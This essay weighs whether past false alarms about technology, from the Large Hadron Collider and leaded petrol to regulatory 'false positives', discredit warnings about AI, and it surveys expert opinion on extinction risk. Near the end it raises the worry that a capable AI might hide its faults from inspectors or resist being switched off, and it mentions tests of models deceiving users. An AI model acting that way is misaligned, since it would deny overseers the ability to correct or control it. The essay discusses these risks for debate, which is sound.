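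The idea that the collider might make black holes began with physicists. According to the standard theory of gravity, it would need about a million billion times more energy to make one. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger over tiny distances. In 2001 two groups calculated that, if such a theory were true, the collider might make a black hole as often as once a second. They were excited rather than frightened, because Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that black holes should lose energy, and ones this small would vanish almost instantly.

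But nobody had observed that process, and critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a Hawaii resident who had studied some physics at university and worked in nuclear medicine, sued with a co-plaintiff in federal court in Honolulu to stop the project. The judge dismissed the case that September because she had no jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear did not entitle Wagner to sue. Neither court had to decide whether the physics was right.

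CERN's physicists had replied with an argument that does not depend on Hawking:

1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Earth all the time, and some collide with more energy than the machine can produce. Nature has already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes on the Earth, which is still here.
2. A critic can object that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it would pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a black hole might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it.
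3. Cosmic rays also hit white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dead stars far denser than the Earth. These would stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were stable and dangerous, they would have eaten the stars long ago, but astronomers can see many that are very old.

Steven Giddings, one of the physicists who had predicted the black holes in 2001, worked out the third step with Michelangelo Mangano of CERN.

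The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues raised a subtler doubt at the time. If physicists calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the chance that their calculation contains a mistake is much higher than that. People should therefore be less certain than a single reassuring calculation would suggest, and independent arguments are valuable. This doesn't mean that the collider was dangerous, since a flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion.

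The machine has been colliding protons, with long breaks, since late 2009. Nobody has detected a black hole.

Sceptics can cite fears about the Large Hadron Collider as the example Guo needed, a false prediction that a new machine would destroy the world. The case is also an example of convincing reassurance, because the physicists took the objection seriously and answered it in detail. Hastings-Woodhouse says that when she first became worried about AI, she searched hard for a similar expert consensus that it was safe and could not find one.

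### Nuclear power

Sceptics also cite nuclear power, usually to argue that excessive fear can itself do harm. The website Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly what 100,000 American homes use in a year. It estimates about 0.03 deaths for nuclear power, including those from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. When Germany closed reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, it burned more coal instead, and the economist Stephen Jarvis and his colleagues estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In Japan, the evacuation around Fukushima contributed to more than 2,000 deaths, many among elderly people, while the government has attributed one death to radiation.

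This is strong evidence that caution can cause deaths, and AI critics who favor caution need an answer to it. Delaying AI could also lead to deaths if it held back new medicines. But fear was only one reason countries built fewer reactors, which were also expensive and often finished years late. Strict rules are also partly why nuclear power's death rate is so low. The reactor at Chernobyl had a dangerous design and no proper containment building, which Western regulators would not have allowed.

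Hastings-Woodhouse found no credible claim that nuclear power stations would end the world. The worst accident opponents feared was a regional disaster like Chernobyl.

### Forecasts of extinction

| Case | What people feared | What experts thought | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary train travel | Madness or damage to the spine | Divided, with some doctors sharing the fear | Tiredness and nausea |
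| Train crashes | Dozens of deaths at a time | Inspectors agreed and asked for better brakes | Many such crashes, then safer trains |
| Overhead electric wires | Deaths in the street | Agreed that high-voltage wires could kill, but disagreed about alternating current | Several deaths, then buried cables |
| Year 2000 bug | Collapse of banking, power and transport | Agreed that the bug was real, but mostly expected limited trouble by late 1999 | Large repairs and scattered failures |
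| Large Hadron Collider | Destruction of the Earth | Almost all physicists saw no danger | No harm |
| Nuclear power | Regional disaster and many cancers | Mostly less worried than the public | A few serious accidents, but far fewer deaths than from coal |

None of these cases involved a forecast of human extinction that had serious expert support. The collider is the only case in which a significant number of people feared the end of the world, and the relevant experts overwhelmingly disagreed with them.

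A sceptic can find a better precedent in the 1920s. Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, describes how prominent people came to believe after the First World War that humanity might soon destroy itself. Winston Churchill wrote in 1924 that mankind now had the tools for "its own extermination", and wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a block of buildings. A year later the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if people could use the energy inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save them from annihilation. Some of their contemporaries also feared machines. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out the human race.

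Harper concludes that people have long foretold doom and "don't appear to be very good at it". He still wants governments to take AI seriously, and he objects mainly to the belief that catastrophe is inevitable. His examples are mixed evidence for a sceptic. Haldane was a distinguished scientist, though not a physicist, and he was wrong to think that only God could prevent annihilation. But he and Churchill foresaw weapons of roughly the right power twenty years early. Those weapons still exist, and Harper says that Cold War fears of nuclear weapons were grounded in real threats, so it would be odd to count those fears as a false alarm.

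The physicists who built the atomic bomb also considered whether it might end the world by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Teller and the colleagues who took him seriously were experts, but he was not forecasting that this would happen. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread, and they were satisfied of this before the bomb test in July 1945.

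## How often past warnings were false

Famous cases such as the red flag and the railway madman can't show how often warnings are false. That would require collecting warnings without regard to how they turned out and then checking each one. Nobody seems to have done this for technology in general. The closest attempts concern health and the environment, where governments keep records and scientists have sometimes settled whether a warning was correct.

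### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, all of them cases of missed warnings. The editors had also asked industry for cases in which a government took precautions against a danger that did not exist, but they say no suitable examples emerged. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to provide some.

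It drew on an earlier study. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had searched for what they called regulatory false positives. In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, repeat their definition, which has two conditions:

1. A government suspected that an activity was risky and acted to reduce the risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label.
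2. Later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. On the scale they borrowed from climate science, high confidence starts at 67 per cent.

The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and reports that accuse campaigners and regulators of overreacting, including *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. To judge each case, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and only then turned to individual papers.

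| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Lung cancer from other people's tobacco smoke |
| Still undecided | 32 | Brain tumours from mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Autism from the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine |
| The accuser looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism |
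| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The people who compiled the original lists were wrong to count the 28 real risks as false alarms. One list included the destruction of the ozone layer.

### The four that were false

Early in 1976 a new strain of influenza broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918–19. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, but about 40 million Americans had the injection before officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

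Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, since the virus might have killed millions. Similarly, buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because there is never a fire. But one of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, and the committee never properly discussed that option.

The other three cases were less dramatic. In 1977 the United States required a warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Most scientists now think the process that causes the cancer in rats does not occur in people. American regulators also delayed food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, for years after animal studies in the 1960s seemed to show harm. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided the country should plant extra corn because it expected a fungus called Southern corn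 leaf blight to ruin the crop again. The fungus returned but did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

Flu and corn blight are diseases, so only two of the four false alarms were about a technology.

### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the study was an excellent idea badly carried out. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he complained that it counted highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real. It also treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements, and statistical associations as causes. Under criteria like these, even an imaginary risk can count as real, which might be why the researchers found so few false alarms.

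Some of the verdicts support him. Hansen and Tickner count monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, among the real risks, although American regulators consider it safe and controlled tests have mostly failed to reproduce the symptoms people blame on it. They also defend the American halt to building nuclear power stations partly by arguing that nuclear electricity is expensive, which is a good reason not to build the stations but is not a danger to anybody.

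Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might sort some cases differently. They print the full list so that others can repeat the work, and say they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few. The chapter does not discuss Cox's examples.

The 32 undecided cases make the share of false alarms very uncertain. If all of them turned out to be harmless and governments had acted on each one, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Evidence already suggests that some are harmless. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

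### Why 4 in 88 is not a base rate

Every case is on the list because somebody had called it a false alarm, so the result does not mean that fewer than 5 per cent of all warnings are false. Similarly, a hospital that investigates 88 complaints of unnecessary surgery and upholds four still doesn't know what share of all its operations were unnecessary, because it hasn't looked at the patients who didn't complain.

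The definition also leaves out any scare that governments did not act on. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Large studies later found no link. The alarm was false and harmful, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The fear that women would get "bicycle face" from cycling would not count either, because nobody banned bicycles over it. The argument from past panics is mostly about public fears of this kind.

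Exaggerated warnings are also hard to classify. ACSH's list of unfounded scares includes cases in which "a very small risk was exaggerated", whereas Hansen and Tickner count a warning as false only if the suspected risk was absent. They list acid rain as a real risk because it damaged spruce and fir forests high in the eastern US mountains. The same government assessment found no known damage to most forests. A warning that acid rain would kill America's forests was therefore a false alarm, even though a warning about the mountain forests was right.

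Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They suggest that false alarms may be rare because regulators try so hard to avoid them. If so, false alarms would become more common if regulators acted on weaker evidence. They also say that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, but they did not count the missed warnings. The agency's volumes consist mostly of missed warnings, so their cases are selected by outcome just as much as they would be in a collection of only false alarms.

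### Mazur's 31 warnings

A smaller count comes closer to a real base rate. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a book about public controversies over technology. The sociologist Allan Mazur took 31 health warnings from it, all from 1948 to 1971, and checked them a generation later. They included warnings about asbestos, the pesticide DDT, the contraceptive pill and thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in the magazine *Resources*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42 per cent) were false.

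Lawless chose the cases because they were controversial, at a time when many of them were still unsettled, so his list is much less likely to favour one outcome. More than half of the warnings were sound, so a sceptic can't say that the feared harm never arrives, but false alarms were too common for a critic to call them rare. With only 31 cases, the true share of false alarms could easily be anything from a quarter to three-fifths, even if the cases were a random sample. All of them were also prominent enough to become public disputes.

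Mazur's verdicts can also be disputed. Hansen and Tickner's table of alleged false alarms attributes seven to him, none of which they classify as false. According to the publisher's description of Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia, while Hansen and Tickner leave the question of electromagnetic fields undecided.

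Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was sound. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from officials or campaigners. They were also more often true when the news was not already full of other health threats. The amount of media hype made no difference. These were only tendencies, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), the book that made DDT notorious, was an exception because she wrote as a journalist and a citizen.

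The tone of a warning is no better a guide to whether it is true. *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (Mazur, 1996) compares two American protest movements of the 1950s, one on the left against radioactive fallout from nuclear tests and one on the right against the fluoride added to drinking water to protect teeth. Both warned that leaders were exposing everybody to small doses of something known to be deadly in large ones. Mazur found their language "often virtually interchangable", though the fear of fallout was better founded. He doesn't think the campaigners against fluoride were simply cranks, because officials began promoting it in 1951 on very thin evidence of its safety.

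### Leaded petrol

None of the four false alarms did nearly as much harm as leaded petrol, one of the best documented missed warnings.

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its new engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead, a lead compound, stopped the knocking. Lead was already known to affect the nerves. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's history of the additive, takes its title from a Greek physician's description of lead in the first century. In 1924 General Motors and its partners set up a company to sell the additive under the name "Ethyl", which did not mention lead.

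The warnings began at once. In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets and be a "serious menace to the public health". When the head of the service asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was confident that the average street would have too little lead in it to detect.

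In October 1924, workers making the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died and another 35 became seriously ill. Workers at a second plant called their workplace "the house of butterflies" because they kept seeing insects that weren't there. The companies blamed the men's carelessness and said motorists were safe.

Defenders of leaded gasoline had a serious argument, because a chemical that kills in concentrated form may be harmless when diluted. The pure additive was so dangerous that decades later, according to The Independent, its makers told a British scientist that if he spilled any he would have to take up the whole floor. But car exhaust contained far less lead, and the question was whether small amounts did harm over many years. General Motors had paid for a government study of animals that breathed exhaust, on terms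 that let the Ethyl company approve the reports. The study found no danger to the public, but critics, including the dean of Harvard Medical School, objected that it had used too few animals for too short a time.

In May 1925 the Public Health Service held a conference in Washington that lasted less than seven hours. Frank Howard of the Ethyl company called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that better motor fuels were essential to civilisation. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country.

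Other experts disagreed with the warnings about leaded gasoline. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, said that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisoning. Few people knew that he was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl company. In private he agreed that lead was a hazard, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on" if society refused every risk of this kind.

The Ethyl company suspended sales of its lead additive for petrol while a committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers for seven months. The committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer exposure and wider use might cause disease, and said the research had to continue. The Public Health Service never continued it, and for the next forty years Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the studies of the additive. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl lead gas history*, says that 90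 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

Motorists could have used alcohol instead of lead to prevent knocking. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a mixture of petrol and alcohol, and praised alcohol for burning cleanly without knocking. Four years later he and his boss told the public that scientists knew of no alternative to lead. Alcohol was more expensive, so avoiding lead would have cost drivers some money.

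Robert Kehoe, the leaded gasoline industry's leading scientist, found lead in workers who didn't handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers who lived far from any factory. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and that the usual amounts were harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson found the mistake after modern lead kept contaminating the rock samples he was using to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before industry. Kehoe's farmers had also been exposed to industrial lead, so their levels couldn't show what was natural. When a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper, he recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it.

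In 1970 General Motors, which had sold its share in the lead additive company Ethyl, announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, which clean exhaust gases. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol to protect health, and a court upheld the order three years later. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

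*Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8 per cent of young children in an American survey of 1976–80 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. American health officials now single out a child for attention at 3.5. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Shanghai began to remove lead from petrol in 1997, and *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that the share of children there with more than 10 micrograms fell from 57.8 to 25.7 per cent within a year.

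*Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three points each. Nobody could measure this loss directly, and the total depends on how much a given amount of lead is assumed to lower IQ. Needleman was also a party to the dispute, because the industry had attacked him for a 1979 study which found that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. But studies in several other countries have since found the same relationship.

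*Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* says there was no convincing evidence that low levels of lead reduced IQ until 1979, the year of Needleman's study. In 1925 the leaded petrol industry could truthfully say that nobody had proved any harm to the public. But nobody had carried out the long study that could have found it, and the government waited almost fifty years to require less lead in petrol.

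### A dataset of predicted disasters

Leaded petrol is a single case, chosen because it ended badly, so it can't show how common missed warnings are. After Grady and Castro's report on tech panics appeared, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed finding out by paying researchers, perhaps up to $20,000, to build a dataset of past claims that a new technology would be catastrophic for society. For each claim, the researchers would record whether several people working on the technology shared the fear and whether the argument could have survived scrutiny at the time. The contributor had asked several people in AI safety, and none of them knew of such a dataset. Nobody seems to have published one since.

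The proposed columns would separate the fear of bicycles from the fear of nuclear weapons, as an AI critic would want. A sceptic would reasonably add others, such as whether the people giving the warning stood to gain from it, whether they had been wrong before, and what the precautions cost.

How the researchers found their cases would matter more than the columns. To avoid a one-sided collection, they could start from a list of technologies, such as everything a 1950 encyclopaedia described as new, and look for warnings about each one.

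Anyone measuring how often past warnings were false would have to record exactly what each person predicted, since warnings about the year 2000 bug, for example, ranged from faulty programs to general collapse. They would also have to record what people did to prevent the harm.

A count of past warnings would miss harms that nobody predicted. Magid, who has written about online safety since the 1990s, says his 1994 guide for parents concentrated on dangers that turned out to be rare. His early work didn't mention cyberbullying. Parents who checked only whether his warnings came true would have thought the internet safer than it was.

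Every prediction of human extinction in a dataset of past warnings would be false or still undecided, because if one had come true, nobody would be left to record it.

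## Whether AI critics lack expertise

If a count of past warnings can't show how likely an AI disaster is, it is natural to ask who is giving the warnings and what they know. This is the basis of the expertise version of the argument from past panics, which has three premises:

1. People who feared earlier technologies did not understand them, and that is why they were wrong.
2. AI critics do not understand AI.
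3. A warning from people who don't understand a technology deserves little weight.

Therefore the warnings about AI deserve little weight.

The first premise fits some cases. Newspaper readers who worried about "electronic brains" in the 1940s knew very little about computers. But the Luddites used their machines every day, and Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, was still badly wrong about unemployment. The Large Hadron Collider does support the argument, because outsiders feared it and the physicists who understood it were right that it was safe.

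The third premise is a reasonable way to decide whom to listen to first, since nobody has time to investigate every warning, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence. If a passenger smells smoke on an aircraft, the crew should still check for a fire, even though the passenger may know nothing about engines.

That leaves the second premise, which is the easiest to check.

### Who gives the warnings

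Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it too.

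In 2023 Bengio estimated the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Warnings from inside the industry intensified in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said their companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down. In September, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human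 ratings, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The other side also has distinguished experts. LeCun calls the fear of extinction wrong and destructive. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that worrying about evil killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A layman can't settle their disagreement with Hinton and Bengio by counting prizes. But the second premise, that the critics don't understand AI, is plainly false of the people who helped invent it.

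The premise that AI critics lack expertise describes the general public better. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that 9 per cent of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in an official survey. In October 2025, 53 per cent of American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). At a Yale meeting in 2023, 42 per cent of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, according to Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023). The group included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, who are presumably not experts in AI.

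Sceptics have some evidence that people who know less about AI fear it more, but this doesn't show that ignorance causes the fear. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. When they asked researchers and the British public about the harms AI might do, both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The two groups disagreed much more about the benefits.

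### What AI researchers think

A few famous people could be unrepresentative, so several groups have surveyed AI researchers more widely. In the latest survey, more than half of the respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). A researcher could support that policy while thinking extinction very unlikely.

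The most recent large survey that covers extinction and has full published details is by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 sets of answers, from about 4.3 per cent of the people they had invited.

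When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions, which overlaps with existential risk.

This is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't show that they think the danger is negligible. A homeowner can worry most about her mortgage and still put the chance of a serious fire at 5 per cent. The answers are also old for this subject. As Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out, the researchers gave them before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

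An older survey, run by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023, asked AI researchers for probabilities. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, took part. It asked a random subset of the participants how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers to this version as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

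In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The respondents already put the chance that very advanced AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were asked from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics also declined, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

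AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95 per cent of the people who answered any question reached the last page, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. When the group looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, their median was also 5 per cent, which suggests that committed AI critics did not produce the result.

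A researcher who has published excellent papers on image recognition but can barely remember thinking about superhuman machines is not an expert on what those machines would do. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar objection to surveys of AI researchers, which they say treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the team, values researchers' answers as evidence of how they perceive risk, but not as predictions.

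AI Impacts largely agrees that the numbers are rough guesses, but defends them because people used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried, and the surveys prove otherwise. This is enough to defeat the second premise, but the 5 per cent figure does not measure the danger.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) has since asked 241 AI models a similar question. Models learn from what people write, so the 10% figure probably reflects the human debate.

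### Four kinds of expertise

"Expert on AI" can mean at least four things. Some people know how to build the systems. Others measure what finished systems do, for instance by testing whether a model will deceive its users or break into a computer. Forecasters try to predict what will happen and when, and track how often they are right. Economists, psychologists and other social scientists study what a technology does to the people who use it or compete with it.

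Expertise in how AI works is a poor guide to skill at predicting its effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a leading expert on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. But radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, and nearly a decade later American hospitals were short of them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing.

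In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, LeCun said in May 2026 that economists, not the heads of AI companies, are the people to ask about AI's effect on employment. In the same interview he called the idea that AI will eliminate 20 per cent of jobs "ridiculously stupid", and said that fear of AI was making some high school students depressed. His rule is sensible, but it also makes him the wrong person to ask about either subject. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, notes that no research shows how warnings about jobs affect high school students.

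| Claim about AI | Expertise it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Today's models can find and exploit flaws in real software | Measuring behaviour |
| The present way of building models will not lead to human-level AI | Building systems and forecasting |
| AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | Judging social effects and forecasting |
| AI companions will leave teenagers lonelier | Judging social effects |
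| There is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years | All four |

The first claim is the easiest to settle, because testers can run a model on a program and see what it does. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the computer security researcher Dawn Song says that her team's tests already show leading models doing what the claim describes. Other people can repeat such tests, so a reader can accept the result without trusting Song's general outlook.

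Nobody has all four kinds of knowledge that the last claim needs. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10 per cent. His work qualifies him to say how current models behave and how well the methods for controlling them work, but not to estimate that chance. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) complains that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is fair, because there are no past superhuman machines from which anyone could calculate a rate.

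The same objection applies to a confident claim that the risk is zero. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers don't yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about what will happen if AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. If that is right, no expert can honestly say that the process will end well either.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting world events, and 80 experts on various dangers. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. After months of argument, the two groups had hardly changed their estimates.

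This is one of the better pieces of evidence for the sceptics, since the superforecasters, who had the best general record, were much less worried about extinction than the specialists. But participants in the same tournament also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of this by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. One question can't show which group is right about extinction, but it suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to AI.

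### Rutherford and Szilard

A sceptic might reply that when experts disagree, people should listen to the calmer ones, because experts who enjoy attention tend to exaggerate. But eminent scientists can also be too reassuring. Stuart Russell's favourite example is Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

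On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist in the world, said in a speech in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read a report of the speech in *The Times*, and it annoyed him. By his own later account, he was crossing a street in London soon afterwards when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an atom could absorb one neutron and release two, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on in a nuclear chain reaction. The Chicago team that included Szilard produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and the atomic bomb followed less than three years later.

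Retellings sometimes simplify the story. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he did not know which element would work, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms split until the end of 1938. Rutherford was right that the methods available to him used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly treated their failure as proof that there would never be a better one.

The case of Rutherford and Szilard shows that a leading expert's dismissal does not settle a question, but it proves very little else. People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be so wrong, and nobody collects the many occasions when a senior physicist called a bad idea moonshine and was right. Szilard was also a physicist, so this was not a dispute between experts and outsiders. He had a specific mechanism that other physicists could examine, which is a better reason to take a warning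 seriously than the fame of the person giving it.

### LeCun's turbojet

LeCun, one of the expert sceptics, argued for calm at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI with asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" Nobody had built a turbojet yet, he said, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. Taylor quotes him as adding that people who realise an AI system isn't safe can simply decide not to build it.

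The argument is that engineers mostly make a machine safe while they develop it, because they can't list its faults before they know its design. The history of the jet engine supports this. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930, but nobody ran one until 1937. The German engines that powered the first jet fighters in service wore out after about 25 hours of flying, partly because the manufacturer was short of heat-resistant metals. Engineers later developed better alloys, and regulators now require the casing around an engine to contain a fan blade that breaks off, a rule that a committee of worried experts could not have written in 1930.

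LeCun's comparison also explains why today's researchers can't present a complete plan for safe superhuman AI, without treating the gap as proof of doom.

AI critics object that jet engines became safe because investigators examined the wreckage after failures, some of them fatal, to find out what had gone wrong. This method works only if people survive each failure and keep control of the next design. The critics worry that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a faulty turbojet, might hide its faults from inspectors or try to stop them from switching it off. In that case, people could lose the chance to learn from the first serious failure.

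A second problem with LeCun's confidence that people would decline to build an unsafe system is that they would have to notice the danger in time, and their competitors would have to stop as well. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

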